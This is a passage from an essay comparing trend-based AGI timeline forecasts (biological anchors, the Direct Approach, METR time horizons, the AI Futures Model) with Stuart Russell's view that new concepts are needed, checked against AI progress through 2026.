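Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that forecasters can learn very little from the brain's computation about how much a different kind of machine will need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have dated AGI by asking when computers would be able to draw 20 watts. How much compute AGI takes depends on the method used to build it, which he thought nobody knew.

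So far this is close to Russell's view, but Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion about timing. He thought Cotra's dates were probably too late, because researchers would find a method that needs less compute long before anyone could afford enough compute for brute force. The need for an unknown idea delays AGI only if known methods would have produced it sooner.

Holden Karnofsky, who was one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms of the model. He replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that it was not meant to find the exact year. Training one giant model is an expensive way to build transformative AI. If that would work by a certain date, transformative AI should arrive by about then, and perhaps earlier if somebody finds a better way.

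This answers Yudkowsky fairly well, because an upper bound still holds if another method needs less compute. It's less effective against Russell, who denies that the compute-heavy method would work. The evolution anchor is the most useful one against his objection, since natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of it. A large enough blind search should in principle be able to do the same.

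Even that bound may be too low. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that an artificial version of evolution would also have to simulate a world for its creatures to live in, which could take far more compute than storing text or running an Atari game. Cotra counts the compute for the nervous systems but not for the world around them. Evolution may also have been lucky. People can only look back from a planet where intelligence evolved, and they don't know how many similar planets it failed to evolve on.

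### When small changes move the date by decades

The anchors matter less than the trends, though they attracted most of the criticism. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that dropping every anchor except the one for a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates.

Models with much the same structure but different growth rates have produced dates about sixty years apart. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, about hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their median answers into Cotra's model, kept her compute requirements, and got a median of about 2090. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox later put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's extended version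 of the model and got an earlier date, about 2030.

The 2090 figure deserves less trust than Cotra's own estimate. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* identifies the doubling time of spending as the biggest cause of the difference between the two, and notes that the superforecasters' numbers for 2024 and 2030 already looked wrong. Their forecasts also answered a question about image classifiers up to 2030, and had to be extrapolated to the end of the century.

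Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress had a similar weakness. It came mainly from a single study, which found that the compute needed to match one image classifier fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, because researchers can't directly optimise a transformative model that nobody has built. The adjustment was reasonable, but it makes a large difference over time. Over twenty years, a halving time of 16 months reduces the compute requirement about 33,000-fold, while a halving time of 30 months reduces it 256-fold. Cotra said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

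Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research criticised her for entering growth rates as fixed numbers. If she had used ranges, as she did for the requirements, the model would have given more probability to both early and late dates. The forecast would then have reflected the uncertainty about growth rates, though the right rates would still have been unknown.

### Three methods that start from AI itself

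**The Direct Approach** replaces the brain with a scaling law. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed it in 2023, using a law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had fitted the year before to a family of language models that included one called Chinchilla:

prediction error = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of text, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The gap between a model's error and *E* therefore measures how much its text differs from human text. The smaller the gap, the more text an ideal judge would have to read to tell the two apart. With a gap of 0.1 per word fragment (in natural-log units), the judge needs about 30 fragments on average to reach odds of 20 to 1, and with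 a gap of 0.001 about 3,000, or several pages.

Barnett and Besiroglu reason that a model whose output passes for a whole scientific paper can probably do the work behind the paper. The compute such a model needs is therefore a rough upper limit on what AI needs to automate that work, and they use trends in compute to estimate when that much will be available. The limit is high because, with Hoffmann's exponents, producing text ten times as long that is still indistinguishable from human writing takes about three million times as much compute.

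The method assumes that the law holds far beyond the sizes anyone has tested, but it does not require a new concept. Russell could object that a law about average error gives little information about rare errors. In a proof, one step may contain the only original idea, and a model that gets every word right except in that step has a very low average error but has not proved the theorem.

Scaling laws can also change, though they are fixed in the formula. Readers of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* noted that Cotra had relied on an older law, in which data grows as the 0.8 power of parameters. Under the newer Chinchilla result, data should grow in proportion to parameters. A network as large as hers would then need a few hundred times more data, but a smaller network trained on more data may do equally well.

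**Time horizons** measure AI systems' ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took between a few seconds and many hours. It gave the same tasks to AI systems and fitted a curve showing how each system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly an hour.

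Growth has since been faster. In early 2026 Astral Codex Ten described the best systems as about to reach the one-day mark. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively.

To get a date, a forecaster has to choose a task length that matters. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used tasks of one month, completed with 80 percent reliability, as the point where AI might start to speed up AI research substantially. With a doubling time of 170 days, that point was four years away. With a doubling time of four months, it was just under three years away. The author had little confidence in extending the trend that far, because growth in compute might slow down, while progress in time horizons might speed up as systems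 became more general.

This method comes closer than the others to measuring one of the abilities Russell says AI lacks, since a month-long project requires the layered planning he describes. It doesn't test whether a system forms those layers the way he has in mind, and METR's tasks have clearer instructions and more easily checked results than most jobs. Timing longer tasks is also slow, because a skilled person has to spend a month on each month-long project.

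**The AI Futures Model** combines time horizons with effective compute. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that in the original version, the forecasters used their judgement to choose the time horizon such a system would need, then used METR's measurements to work out the effective compute required. Kokotajlo cut his required time horizon from three years to one after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, which at his doubling time brings the milestone forward by about six months.

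The model then accounts for AI's effect on research. AI that writes code lets a laboratory run more experiments, and AI with better judgement chooses more useful ones. Both speed up algorithmic progress, although discoveries become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Davidson had already added a similar feedback loop to biological anchors in 2023. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the main value of Davidson's model is that it exposes the assumptions behind any prediction about the speed of takeoff.

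### Are future ideas already in the trend?

These methods don't predict which ideas researchers will have. They assume that new ideas will keep arriving at the rate reflected in past progress or, in models with a research loop, at a rate estimated partly from past data. An idea usually enters such a model as a reduction in the compute needed, so one that cuts the compute for training to a third has the same effect as three times more compute. Russell's missing concepts don't fit this scheme, because if a system can't do something at any scale, no amount of compute can substitute for the idea that would let it.

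Cotra considered both steady improvement and "breakthrough" progress, which would make it feasible to train a transformative model when it had been impossible before. But she based her trend on steady improvement because that is the kind with data.

The argument for the assumption is that there are many ideas and their effects tend to average out. The 44-fold gain in image classification came from several different designs, yet the results lay close to a smooth curve. The running time of software for a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that advances that jump many years ahead of the previous trend are extremely rare across technologies, and it finds no convincing reason to expect one in AI.

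Russell is talking about perhaps four ideas, though, and averages don't help much with so few. AI's trends have also bent before. Astral Codex Ten identifies two bends, one around 2010, when training runs began to grow much faster, and one around 2024, when time horizons did the same with the arrival of reasoning models. Someone who had extended the time-horizon trend in 2023 would have forecast too little progress. A trend could just as well bend downwards if existing methods reached a limit before anyone found the idea needed to get past it.

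The past rate of discovery also depended on rapid growth in the number of researchers and in their computing power, which may not last. A slowdown in investment would probably slow the ideas as well. An idea that saves little compute on a small model may also save a great deal on a large one. For this reason, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual picture of effective compute oversimplified, and past savings are an uncertain guide to future ones. The AI Futures Model can let the rate of discovery change, but its estimate of how quickly good ideas run out still has to come from the same short history.

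## How both approaches compare with AI progress since 2019

Russell seldom dated his predictions, but he described some things that a machine with real understanding would be able to do, and others that he thought deep learning would never be able to do. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to check several of these claims.

### A chemistry exam and a factory

In the 2018 interview that Martin Ford published as *Stuart J. Russell*, Russell proposed a test of language understanding. A system would read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, not multiple-choice ones, "for the right reasons" and with its derivations shown. He thought that a system that managed this in a principled way should be able to go on to textbooks on physics, biology and materials.

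By 2026 AI could solve much harder problems than these, at least in mathematics. In September an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reports that this took 88 hours and describes hundreds of other important results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had spent decades trying to reach.

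A right answer can come from bad reasoning, which is why Russell asked for derivations. In mathematics the derivation matters most, and a program called a proof checker can test every step of a formally written proof. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote such proofs for three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. A solution to a famous open problem also has to include the derivation, and an AI system can't simply have copied it from its training data.

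Such systems would very likely pass a chemistry exam, but they did not learn chemistry the way Russell described. His imaginary system learns it from one book, while these systems had read an enormous amount of science, probably including many chemistry textbooks with worked problems. A stricter version of his test would use a textbook on a subject missing from the training data.

Russell also told Ford there was "no possibility" that purely deep-learning systems could organise long, complex activities such as building a factory. He said such a system would have to learn from billions of examples of factory building, and that no such data exist.

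Russell was right that there aren't billions of examples of factories to learn from, but probably wrong that a network would need them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) mentions a web browser, a C compiler and a new version of a large computer game among the projects that AI agents had completed by March 2026. Each would take a person weeks or months. There aren't billions of browsers to learn from either, though the agents were helped by unusually precise instructions. A real factory also needs suppliers, permits and people on site, and none of the 2026 projects involved anything comparable.

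Russell could still defend the statement by stressing the word "purely". An agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error messages relies on ordinary software as well as a neural network, much as AlphaGo combined a network with classical search. But on that reading, his statement doesn't apply to most of the agents people use.

The software projects also bear on the ability Russell considered most important, building plans in layers. Cotra points out that large projects are easier to divide than small ones. Several people can usefully share a month of work, but not the debugging of one failing test. So if agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers and split a much larger project among the rest. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that need no shared understanding might itself take two months.

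Agents presumably learned to divide up work from plans and manuals that people wrote. Russell wanted a robot to discover a useful action, such as standing up, without anyone describing it first. The agents' success therefore shows that AI can use layers of planning, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can invent them.

### The swing back to logic

In 2022 Russell thought it likely that within ten years the field would turn away from end-to-end deep learning, in which a network learns every step from raw data to answer. It would return to modular systems built on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to raw perceptual data. He gave six reasons, including the fragility of deep learning, the possible failure of flagship projects such as self-driving cars, and the benefit of improving a system by supplying knowledge instead of training data.

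The prediction has until 2032 to come true, but so far the field has moved in the opposite direction. In the leading systems, a large network does most of the reasoning and logic plays a supporting role. In AlphaProof, for example, a network proposes the steps of a proof and a logical program checks them. Russell was right that supplying knowledge would be valuable. People now constantly give models documents to read, though these are written in ordinary language rather than logic.

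Russell made a more successful forecast in the same essay. He wrote that language understanding might advance as much in the next decade as image understanding had in the last, which would make intelligent personal assistants possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, in November 2022.

### What AI still does badly, or hasn't shown it can do

Russell told Ford that early AGI systems would be "very spiky", with abilities unlike a person's. AI in 2026 is not AGI, but it fits that description. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields of mathematics. This ability is close to inventing concepts, which Russell lists as missing. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without it. That is a good argument that AI can be extremely useful without inventing new fields, but AGI has to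 match people at everything they do well, and some people invent fields.

There is less evidence on learning. The mathematics results don't measure how many examples a system needs to learn something new, so they leave Russell's complaint about inefficient learning largely unanswered. They also don't test continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience on the job. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so an agent on a long project has to keep notes and reread them. This works better than one might expect, but it's not obvious that notes can replace the skill a person builds over a year.

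Physical work is the largest gap. The tasks Russell expected of AGI included designing a new high-speed watercraft and laying the table for dinner. The results of 2026 make designing the watercraft look plausible, but they are no evidence about whether AI could lay the table.

### Were reasoning models a new idea?

How much these gains count against Russell depends on what produced them. This is hardest to judge for reasoning models, which brought the faster progress since 2024. They use both reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, the calculation a model does while it works on a question.

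Astral Codex Ten doesn't regard the change as a paradigm shift. Yudkowsky had expected an advance so different from earlier ones that forecasters could not express it as a saving in compute, and Astral Codex Ten finds that none had occurred by early 2026. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disagrees, estimating that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Something other than bigger training runs must therefore explain much of the progress, though the essay says that reasoning models feel like a smaller change than the transformer did.

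A reader's reply to that essay suggests that the gain was largely a one-off, because companies had used hardly any reinforcement learning on language models before and could increase it quickly from a low base, and because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but likewise predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute.

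Reasoning models bear on Russell's case because they made progress on managing mental activity, which he had listed as a missing capability. A reasoning model can set a smaller goal, try a special case, detect a mistake and abandon a whole approach. These habits emerged in training without anyone programming them individually.

If training language models with reinforcement learning was a conceptual breakthrough, Russell was right that AI needed one. But it came only five years after his 2019 book, and it depended on scale, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct solutions that the model sometimes finds. Small language models hardly ever found any to hard problems. If this training method counts as one of his four breakthroughs, three remain. If each of those also took five years, one after another, the last would arrive around 2039.

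If using reinforcement learning to train AI to manage its thoughts wasn't a breakthrough, then AI gained a good part of a missing ability through engineering and compute, and Russell's claim that AGI needs new concepts loses much of its support. This reading fits his own standards better. He called Deep Blue a demo because its main ideas were decades old, and reinforcement learning is decades old too. He could fairly reply that managing thoughts in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, is the easy part of the problem, but this reply would be stronger if he had made the distinction beforehand.

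### The forecasters' record

Trend-based forecasters also made many mistakes, mostly by expecting too little progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's biological anchors model came close on spending and hardware prices but assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent. Her estimate was based on an image-recognition task for which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, and later research showed much faster progress on harder tasks. As a result, she and Tom Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, these rates compound to 600-fold and 140,000-fold increases.

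Crox used measured growth rates to estimate a date of about 2030 for AGI, which matches what many forecasters now believe. AGI has not arrived, so this agreement can't show that the model is right. The model does have more limited support, because effective compute turned out to be a useful way to describe progress.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* explains why the errors in a forecast may not cancel out. Suppose an estimate multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two. Some will be too high and others too low, so the result is typically wrong by a factor of only four or five. But if one guess is wrong by an infinite factor, so is the result. Russell's objection is of this second kind, because he thinks no amount of compute is enough for some abilities.

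In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups, including his own. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize kind | About 2054 | September 2026 |
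| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: time horizon at 80 percent reliability | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

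Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Todd attributes his errors partly to doubting that the faster trend since 2024 would last. He had often forecast progress midway between the old trend and the new one. He also gave only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a problem like Navier–Stokes by the end of 2027.

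The table only partly vindicates trend extrapolation, because a forecaster who simply extended the older trend would also have been too slow. In January 2026, for example, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In February METR already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra expected more than 100 by the end of the year. The measurements had also become very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set contained only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once.

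Mathematics and programming are also where AI has improved fastest, partly because a computer can check the answers. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

### Dates that moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project's frequent revisions show how sensitive its forecasts are. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which was their most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved back from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace,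 an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent.

The group's dates became only slightly earlier in August, but much earlier three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

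Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

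The estimate is less firm than that interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. The estimate also depends heavily on data from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and nearly all of the best models can now solve many of them.

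If the doubling is real, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that more compute and better algorithms each produced half of the earlier progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. But algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments as well as research labour. If the two matter equally, tripling it takes about nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine, then suggests about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain. The two figures are close, but both are rough, and people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

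The AI Futures Project calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. When the group kept only the model runs that matched this figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. This single, uncertain estimate of the present pace moved the forecast by well over a year.

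These findings weaken Russell's claim that better machines have no effect on when breakthroughs arrive, but they don't refute it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". AI may be speeding up the refinement of known methods far more than the search for new concepts. Patel thinks this distinction matters little in practice. He argues that deep learning has advanced for 15 years without much new theory, mostly by combining and testing existing ideas, and that AI is very good at this.

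### The case for later dates

Others share Russell's doubt that scaling is enough. In a survey for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This supports Russell's view that something is missing, but it doesn't show when the missing ideas will come. The survey also took place before most of the results described here.

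Most forecasts in 2026 put AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the people with later dates tended to expect the current approach to fail. Russell also doubts the current approach, but his reasons don't require a late date, because the ideas he thinks are missing could come soon.

Some people who accept METR's findings still doubt the earliest dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He also worries that some people are overreacting, and asks why METR's report changed so many minds when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.
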